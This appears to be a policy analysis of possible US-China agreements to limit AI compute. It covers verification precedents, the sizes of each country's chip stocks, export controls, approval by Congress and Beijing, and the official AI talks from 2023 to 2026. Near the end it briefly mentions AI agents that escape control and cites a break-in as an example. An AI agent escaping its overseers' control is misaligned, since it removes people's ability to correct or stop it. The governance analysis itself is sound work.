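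Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them, but failed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed more limited access. The tools American negotiators devised for it included a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

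Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study, so their findings don't prove that the same trade-off explains most failures. But the arms races in those cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are hard to dismiss as oddities.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a general dilemma in which governments want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Like a battleship, a large data centre takes a long time to build, and satellites can see it. Its use is harder to check, as with interwar aviation, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Satellites and spies might therefore be enough to check a cap on very large sites, but a limit on training runs would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside.

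The two governments would worry about different secrets. American data centres belong to private companies and hold the models and methods that make up much of the country's lead. The Chinese government has more to hide about itself. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a government that conceals the condition of its economy, its armed forces and its internal disputes, so Beijing might find the same inspection harder to accept than Washington would. Plan A eases the American problem by publishing the algorithms, which leaves less for an inspector to steal, but the United States would then give away some of what it feared losing.

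A neutral inspector could help if both sides trusted it, though the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives China a reason to doubt one. A device that reports only whether a data centre is following the rules seems more promising, because it works on the same principle as the missile sensor. The monitoring equipment described earlier can catch cheating and, if it reveals little else, also makes the deal more valuable to the government under inspection.

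A change in domestic politics might matter as much as an AI accident. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible. States that had expected their rival to deceive them may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If the United States and China followed that pattern, a succession in Beijing or an election in Washington could create an opening.

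### How large the American lead is

Compute is the easiest part of the race to measure, but estimates of it still differ. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71%. By these figures, American companies own at least 14 times as much compute as Chinese ones. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's note that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States 75% and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Plan A assumes a ratio of ten to one.

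The reason for the gap between 5% and 15% is unclear, though smuggled chips could explain part of it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents. If its count of owners missed all of them, China's share would rise to perhaps 9%. Chinese negotiators would presumably know their own total better than Washington does, and they might not want to correct an estimate that was too low. This is the kind of private information that Fearon describes.

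China's own chips won't close the gap soon. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The planned output would equal about 360,000 H100s, roughly half of what smugglers are thought to have brought in by the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that pace, a country has to triple its own stock every year to keep its share.

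Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. The main constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) predicted that China's chip factories would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. The two views are compatible, because a factory that can make plenty of processors still needs memory to go with them. Production is also slow, at about eight months for a Huawei processor compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to an estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

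The two countries' best models are much closer together than their chips are. *US vs China*, a website that compiles public figures, cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that the leading American model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026. In early 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. The comparison uses a leaderboard on which people vote for the answer they prefer, so it could miss a large difference on long or difficult tasks. The comparison is also months old, and the field changes quickly.

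### Who gains by waiting

American leverage may not be shrinking. The American lead in chips was still growing at the end of 2025 and looks secure for several years, unless Washington sells China the chips it lacks. The lead in models is smaller and easier to lose, because a rival can copy methods faster than it can build factories.

China may be planning around America's lead in compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that a tenfold lead is worth only one to two years of progress. It describes a Chinese strategy of accepting that delay for about ten years while building up its chip industry and using AI in factories, robots and weapons.

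In the worked example, a shrinking lead makes an agreement easier to reach. When the American chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the minimum danger at which both governments accept the weaker deal drops from 26% to 17%. But governments look ahead. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It would prefer a settlement on today's terms, but the rising state can't commit to keeping those terms later.

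If the United States expects China to catch up in chips during the 2030s and superintelligence to come after that, it should want a deal soon, while its position is strong, and China should prefer to wait. If superintelligence is coming before 2030, China should want the deal now, because it would lose the race before its chip factories were ready, and the United States would be tempted to keep racing.

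The two governments may not see it in either of these ways. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would be less relaxed about a delay of a year or two. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) says that China treats AI as a means to other ends, while the Trump administration sees it as a race the United States can and should win. If Beijing thinks it has plenty of time and Washington thinks it will win, neither has much reason to hurry into an agreement. Both accounts date from 2025, before the two governments began their dialogue, so they may understate how concerned the governments are now.

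### Whether the deal would strengthen China

Besides his doubts about the off switch, Davidson worries that Plan A would help China win a later race. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed any data centres, China would start the next race with more compute and better algorithms relative to the United States than it has today. If both sides used the switch, the United States would regain its lead in compute, but Forethought points out that China would still have the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson finds it very plausible that China would end up dominant, given its industrial strength. He thinks Chinese dominance would probably produce a single global dictator.

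How much this should bother Washington depends on how likely the deal is to fail. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose all of those cases count as collapses. In the worked example, with the better deal and a q of 20%, racing now is worth 36 to the United States. If a collapse left the race even, racing later would be worth only 20, so signing would be worth 0.52 × 45 + 0.48 × 20 = 33 and Washington should refuse. If a collapse left the American lead intact, signing would be worth about 41 and Washington should accept. For China, racing now is worth 4 and signing is worth 33 if a collapse leaves the race even, so it would sign at once.

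Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal nothing that would help in a war, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. They argue that a state with perfect inspections would catch its rival at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This argument is weaker under Plan A, because the United States could catch China immediately and still be worse off than if it had never signed, since it would already have lost much of its lead.

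Davidson calls his objection "far from decisive". He believes the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance, but he would like versions that keep more of the present balance. The example suggests that China could accept such versions, since racing is worth so little to it once the danger is substantial.

### Whether a shared interest is enough

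Friedman doubts that any such version would suit both governments. He accepts that both could reasonably fear losing control of AI, but argues that this shared fear doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sees the research or who inspects sites with military links. Plan A attracts China by offering it algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage instead, Beijing would see it as containment, and better inspections wouldn't resolve either side's objections.

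He also doubts that Chinese leaders will agree to a deal once they grasp what superintelligence means. They might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. He notes that the Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to the regime's security. In the example, this would make the deal worth much less than 45 to China, and Washington might no longer appear to be the only obstacle. Werbach argues more narrowly that neither government is likely to give up uses of AI with military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks.

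thezvi's reply to people who say that America or China would never agree is "Not with that attitude", followed by a request that they work out an alternative. This is a fair challenge to critics who accept the danger, but it doesn't give either government a reason to sign. thezvi has a stronger point about how fast politics can move. The American government's response to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. thezvi also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a contributor to Plan A, who thinks that verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest badly or only in part.

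The bargaining model answers Friedman better, but only partly. Quotas, reserves and trade concessions can all vary, so the distribution of benefits doesn't have to favour one side too much, as he assumes it must. The range of terms that both governments would accept also grows with the perceived danger. His objection still leaves the problem of commitment. A split that suits both governments when they sign may suit neither five years later, and inspectors can report a breach, but their report may not give anyone a reason to keep the deal.

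Friedman would start with smaller agreements, such as notifications, inspections of declared civilian data centres, and relief from export controls that the United States could withdraw if China didn't comply. Fearon's work supports this approach. He finds that when rivals bargain over a source of power, the commitment problem leads to war only if even the smallest concession would shift the balance sharply. Chips are easy to hand over in small numbers, so each government could give up a little and see what the other did before going further.

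The drawback of small steps is that they are slow, because each one has to last long enough for each side to learn whether the other has kept its word. Taking years over them would suit governments that expect superintelligence in the 2040s, but if it is only a few years away, they might have got no further than exchanging notifications when it arrives.

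## Who controls the chips and who could approve sharing them

American chips already reach China without any agreement about AI safety. Washington decides which chips American companies may sell there, and Beijing decides which of them Chinese companies may buy. Both have changed their policies several times since 2022, and how they did so is good evidence of what each would want in exchange for compute. Many more people would have to approve a level 4 agreement than a chip sale, especially in Washington.

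### Selling chips to China

In October 2022 the US government barred the export to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the government tightened its limits to cover those too. Nvidia cut down another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, agreed in July to allow them again, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

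In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that the decision followed trade negotiations. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the terms the Commerce Department set in January 2026. The department would judge each application separately instead of presuming a refusal. Sellers could ship to China and Macau at most half the quantity they shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. The chips therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

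The one-half limit is the closest either government has come to adopting a compute quota. Like the quotas in Plan A, it fixes a ratio between the two countries. But Washington set it alone, to protect American customers' supply, and it covers only older chips. None of these terms limits the size of the models a buyer may train.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then. Some did later, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the three months to late October. In November it stopped shipping them without explanation.

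### Why Beijing turned chips away

China caused much of the delay. Chinese authorities reportedly approved imports of the H200 in March 2026 (PC Gamer, *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*, 2026). By July, officials were telling companies that they could buy only limited quantities, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and should use Chinese processors to run their models. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. CNA reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

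The H200 calculates at about the same speed as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could do more work than all the 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. Chinese companies plainly wanted H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them was on offer in mainland China for more than six million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. He is probably right about the government's motives, but they are weak evidence of what the companies would buy if they were free to.

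Beijing is making its companies do without some American chips now in the hope that they will need fewer later. It has turned away hundreds of thousands of chips because it doesn't want to rely on American technology, so it is unlikely to welcome data centres that stop working unless they receive coded messages from Washington. This is a serious problem for a level 5 agreement. A level 4 agreement is easier to reconcile with the policy, because a cap on each country's compute could let China fill its share with its own chips.

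### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies don't need to own chips to use them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract for access to 15,000 Blackwells owned by a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In May 2026, Tan described these arrangements as perfectly legal, because US rules restricted where chips could go but placed far fewer limits on who could use them remotely.

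In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, well below the size of INF Tech's cluster. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

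The department also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this may surprise companies that had read the earlier rules as permitting it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

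Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after the department released the rule. The Chinese account of the meeting didn't mention chips. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwells in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced chips, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. So at the end of 2026, American policy was to sell China older chips, but Nvidia wasn't shipping them and Beijing wasn't letting most of them in.

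### What chips have been worth so far

Both governments have treated chips as something to bargain with. Washington has allowed sales in return for a share of the proceeds, and Tan writes that it kept its supply of Chinese rare earths partly by suspending an expansion of its export controls. This shows that the United States will let China have more compute in exchange for something it wants, which some of its officials would once have ruled out. But it has only allowed sales of chips it regards as second-rate, and it has not asked China to limit its AI in return. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describe the policy as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of advanced computing power.

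Trading chips for commitments on AI safety would be a step closer to a compute-sharing agreement. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that the United States should reject, as it did in 2024, any deal that eases export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He would rather the two countries discuss how to test models for extreme risks, which would be level 3.

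Singer's case rests largely on a change in China. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said that the lab's results resembled his company's. If China already has reasons to take such risks seriously, the United States needn't offer it chips to do so. A practical objection to the exchange is that chips sent to China would stay there even if its promise to test models carefully lapsed the following year.

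The opposing argument is that American leverage is shrinking. Tan reports that Beijing increasingly requires companies to use Chinese chips, has responded coolly to the offer of H200s, and may restrict imports further. If American chips will win fewer concessions each year, Washington should trade them for something valuable while it can. It has already given up some controls in exchange for minerals, and verified limits on dangerous AI would arguably be worth more.

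*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, opposes new export restrictions that Congress is considering and compares them to a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded to that law by building satellites without American parts. He says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and blames Biden-era controls for creating the opening. The controls probably did help Huawei, but Beijing was holding back American chips that Washington had approved, so selling more of them might not have changed much.

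Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders would take a proposal on safety seriously. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to an obvious and neglected disaster. MIRI wants an international treaty and chose quotations that support one. Ding also proposed working through the United Nations, so he was not offering Washington a bilateral deal.

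Singer's objection seems right for a bare promise of safer practice. It is weaker against level 4, because the United States could deliver the chips to licensed sites in batches and stop if inspectors found a breach. The United States would have trouble choosing which chips to offer, though. China has turned away most of the H200s, so offering them would gain little. Blackwells would interest China more, but they are the chips Congress is trying hardest to keep out of the country.

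### What a president could sign

The US Constitution lets a president make a treaty if two thirds of the senators voting agree, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate that meets in January 2027 will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, so a treaty that every Democrat supported would still need 11 Republicans. Either party would have more than the 34 votes needed to block it.

Presidents conclude most international agreements without a treaty vote. Congress can approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, which takes a majority in each house and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate. If every Democrat voted in favour, the law would need four Republican votes, compared with eleven for a treaty. A president can also make an agreement alone if it deals with something already within his powers, as was the case with the incident channel.

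Limits on compute are less likely to fall within those powers. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, the executive can't commit the United States to a militarily significant limit on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. A president might argue that a commercial data centre isn't an armament. Opponents could reply that the Pentagon uses the same chips for work on automated targeting, as Tan notes, and that two governments would be unlikely to inspect each other's data centres if the contents had no military value.

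A president could avoid the question by making a political commitment, which has no legal force. He might announce that the United States would observe a ceiling for as long as China did. He could do this quickly, but his successor could drop the commitment on the first day. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without Senate approval, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. That gives Chinese negotiators good reason to ask for an agreement that Congress has approved.

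### Why export law isn't enough

Export law gives the president wide power over what China receives. Trump used it to allow H200 exports without asking Congress, and his administration used it again to restrict rented chips. The restriction on rented chips shows how far an administration can stretch its authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had previously advised that its rules did not cover computing as a service. BIS had supported a bill to give it that power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, had twice passed the House but was not yet law when BIS imposed the restriction.

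The administration was also divided. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department, although he later played down the disagreement. A president who wanted a compute-sharing agreement would have to settle this kind of dispute among his officials before he negotiated with China.

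A level 4 agreement would have to cap American compute as well as Chinese, but export law can't be used to cap American compute. Private companies own nearly all of that compute, and Tan explains that a sale to an American company operating in the United States is not an export, so BIS has no authority over it.

Ordering those companies to stop building data centres, or to admit Chinese auditors, would almost certainly require a new law. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do it without Congress. A president could try to use emergency powers over AI companies, but they would sue, and it would be unwise to base an agreement with China on orders that a court might overturn.

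The companies could also agree to limits voluntarily. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in each company. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on chips or training runs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of compute, did not sign. Still, it shows that a president can get several rival companies to accept outside auditors in principle without a vote in Congress. A voluntary ceiling on compute would be a much bigger concession, and rivals that agreed to hold back production might need protection from antitrust law.

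### Who in Washington wants a deal

Trump has been reluctant to slow AI down. In mid-September 2026 he said that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail the technology needed, Axios reported. Two weeks later he vowed never to "stifle" it (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, 2026). Yet in November he and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent described one result as a shared rule that a human must be involved in any major military operation. That rule places no burden on the AI companies, so Trump could agree to it without giving up his opposition to slowing them. Still, the agreement suggests that he minds restrictions less when he has negotiated them himself.

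Some of the companies have asked for a slower pace. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, but warns that China could dominate the world if the United States accepted limits and China broke them.

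Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the same essay urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The essay also asked for action against smuggling and rented compute. These requests suit Anthropic's commercial interests. Tighter controls may also make a deal harder to reach, because the United States has less reason to accept one if it is more confident of winning, as in the worked example. However, they would give Washington more to offer China.

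Nvidia has lobbied for more sales and fewer controls. In 2025 it led a successful campaign to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying its chips, from the annual defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia would like China to have more chips but has no obvious reason to want a cap on global purchases. Both Nvidia and the opponents of chip sales could therefore oppose a compute-sharing agreement.

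Nvidia's influence fell sharply in November 2026, after a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing denies trying to spy on him. Within weeks, leaders in both houses had agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
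- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

These had not become law by early December. If they do, a president would need Congress to change the law before he could offer China better chips, unless the final text let him make exceptions. The Chip Security Act could still help a later agreement, because inspectors would need much the same records to verify a quota as the Act would require. Nvidia used to object that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible, but it now requires some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that reports where its chips are.

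The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are unlikely to be softer on chip sales. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senators Schumer, Warren and Kim held a news conference to press Trump about his dealings with Xi during the September summit. Warren supports all three bills. But many Democrats also want to regulate AI at home. Lau and colleagues report that one House Democrat is rewriting a bill to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Regardless of its sponsors' views on China, such a law would give the government some of the powers over American companies that level 4 requires.

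Public opinion is only a rough guide to whether voters would support an agreement. In an NBC exit poll at the November elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But voters who object to a data centre near their homes may object even more to Chinese inspectors inside it.

### Who decides in Beijing

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. A decision as large as a limit on compute would go to him and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but it does not refuse what the party leadership has decided. Xi therefore needs far fewer votes than an American president, though he still has to weigh the interests of the military, the security services and the ministries.

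Several of those ministries are involved in AI. The industry ministry and the state planning agency deal with chip imports, and the commerce ministry threatens retaliation when Washington tightens its controls. The Foreign Ministry has a Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke at a United Nations meeting in Xi'an in August 2026 (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, 2026). Diplomats like Sun would probably conduct the talks, but they don't control the chips.

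A few advisers connect these officials with researchers who worry about AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three who are prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. They bring these concerns to senior leaders, but it is much less clear that they could persuade Xi to open Chinese data centres to Americans.

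Chinese officials usually present the United States as the obstacle. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for a global effort to govern AI and objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026). In September, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of pursuing a "computing power monopoly" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An agreement that raised China's share of the world's compute would directly address that complaint.

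When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. His remarks in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) stop short of rejecting a slowdown, though many headlines treated them as a rejection. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that Guo did not directly address the proposal. He may have been answering Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, which the reporter's question had also mentioned.

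The state tabloid Global Times was blunter. According to Forbes BiH, it called the essay a Cold War script in which the United States would first choke off China's development to widen the gap and then offer Beijing a conditional slowdown. This description is hostile, but it gets the order of Amodei's steps roughly right. A Chinese official who believed it would expect any American offer to freeze China in second place, and would want some relief from export controls before discussing limits.

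Inspection would raise further objections. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", and cited calls in Congress for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. China would have the same suspicion of any monitoring equipment designed by Americans, so the two countries might have to develop it together. China does not refuse all foreign inspection, since it admits international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But those inspectors work for an international body, and they learn much less about the state from a chemical plant than they might from a data centre.

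Beijing has also come to rely on Trump personally. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs him to stop the "spiral" of new controls. Relying on him is a reasonable way to delay an export rule, but a weak basis for an agreement that has to last ten years, since he has two years left in office.

### The approvals for level 4

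A level 4 agreement would combine several decisions, and the two leaders could not make the same ones alone.

| Decision | Could the US president make it alone? | Could Xi make it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Open negotiations and exchange drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Let China have more American chips | Mostly, but much less so if the AI Overwatch Act passes | Yes, by approving imports |
| Promise to observe a ceiling on compute | Yes, as a political commitment | Yes |
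| Make the ceiling legally binding | No; 67 senators or an act of Congress | In practice, yes |
| Impose it on companies at home | Probably not without a new law | Yes |
| Admit foreign inspectors to private data centres | Only where the owners agree | Yes, though the security services would probably object |
| Bind the next leader | No; Congress can make withdrawal harder | No |

Xi can approve almost anything, but approving a sharing agreement would be harder in practice than on paper because he would also take the blame if American inspectors learned something they shouldn't.

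A US president could act fastest by combining steps he can take alone. He could announce a ceiling, persuade the largest companies to observe it and admit inspectors, and license more chips for China in stages as China also observed the ceiling and admitted inspectors. This would amount to level 4 for as long as the companies cooperated, and Congress could later make it law. Xi would have to decide whether to open China's data centres in return for a promise that might expire in January 2029.

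## Official US-China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

The two governments' official talks have dealt with much smaller matters than foreign inspectors in data centres. From November 2023 to November 2026, they took six steps that bear directly on AI. The most ambitious was a September 2026 agreement to warn each other of serious incidents (level 2), but they had yet to settle how the warnings would work.

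| Date | Step | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Text endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union | 1 |
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | Separate statements | 1 |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same point in separate statements | Outside the scale |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to hold new AI talks | Understanding between the leaders | 1 |
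| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Separate statements | 1, with 2 agreed in principle |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | A US official's spoken account | Outside the scale |

The two understandings about human control fall outside the scale because they concern which decisions armed forces may leave to machines. They don't require either government to share information with the other, and they don't affect either government's chips.

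### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and commits its signatories to keep meeting and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. China's delegate, the vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI. Chinese officials have repeatedly invoked that principle, which is hard to reconcile with American export controls.

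In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI directly. The talks took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department met a Chinese delegation in Geneva led by Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. American officials had said beforehand that their restrictions on technology were not up for negotiation.

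Washington afterwards called the talks candid and constructive, and said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The Americans had sent technology specialists, while the Chinese had sent their expert on America, which may help explain why the Americans wanted to discuss AI risks and the Chinese wanted to discuss relations between the two countries. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting. The two governments did cosponsor each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations that year, but neither resolution was binding.

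Biden and Xi went a little further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese summary included the same point. They did not say what human control would require or how anyone could check it. A president could keep the promise while his officers relied on AI for everything that led up to the decision, from reading satellite images to ranking targets. The promise was also easy to make, since neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. But it was the first time the two had jointly ruled out a use of AI, and they did it without a crisis.

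### Eighteen months without a new agreement

The Geneva talks did not resume after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not. In July the White House published a plan to win the AI race and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. By then, each government was courting other countries with its own programme.

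Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. The Chinese summary of the meeting listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious disease among the subjects on which the two countries might cooperate, but the leaders did not set up talks on AI.

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The former officials in Chow's article think the talks are worth having because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it should also worry Beijing. Coe and Vaynman found with weapons inspections that a government is reluctant to reveal things that would help its rival, and American advocates are openly presenting such disclosures as a benefit of the talks.

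### The September agreement

Economic officials ran the first session four months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline and would look for common ground on dangers such as AI agents that escape control. The Hugging Face break-in two months earlier was an obvious example of this danger. The two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in November, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

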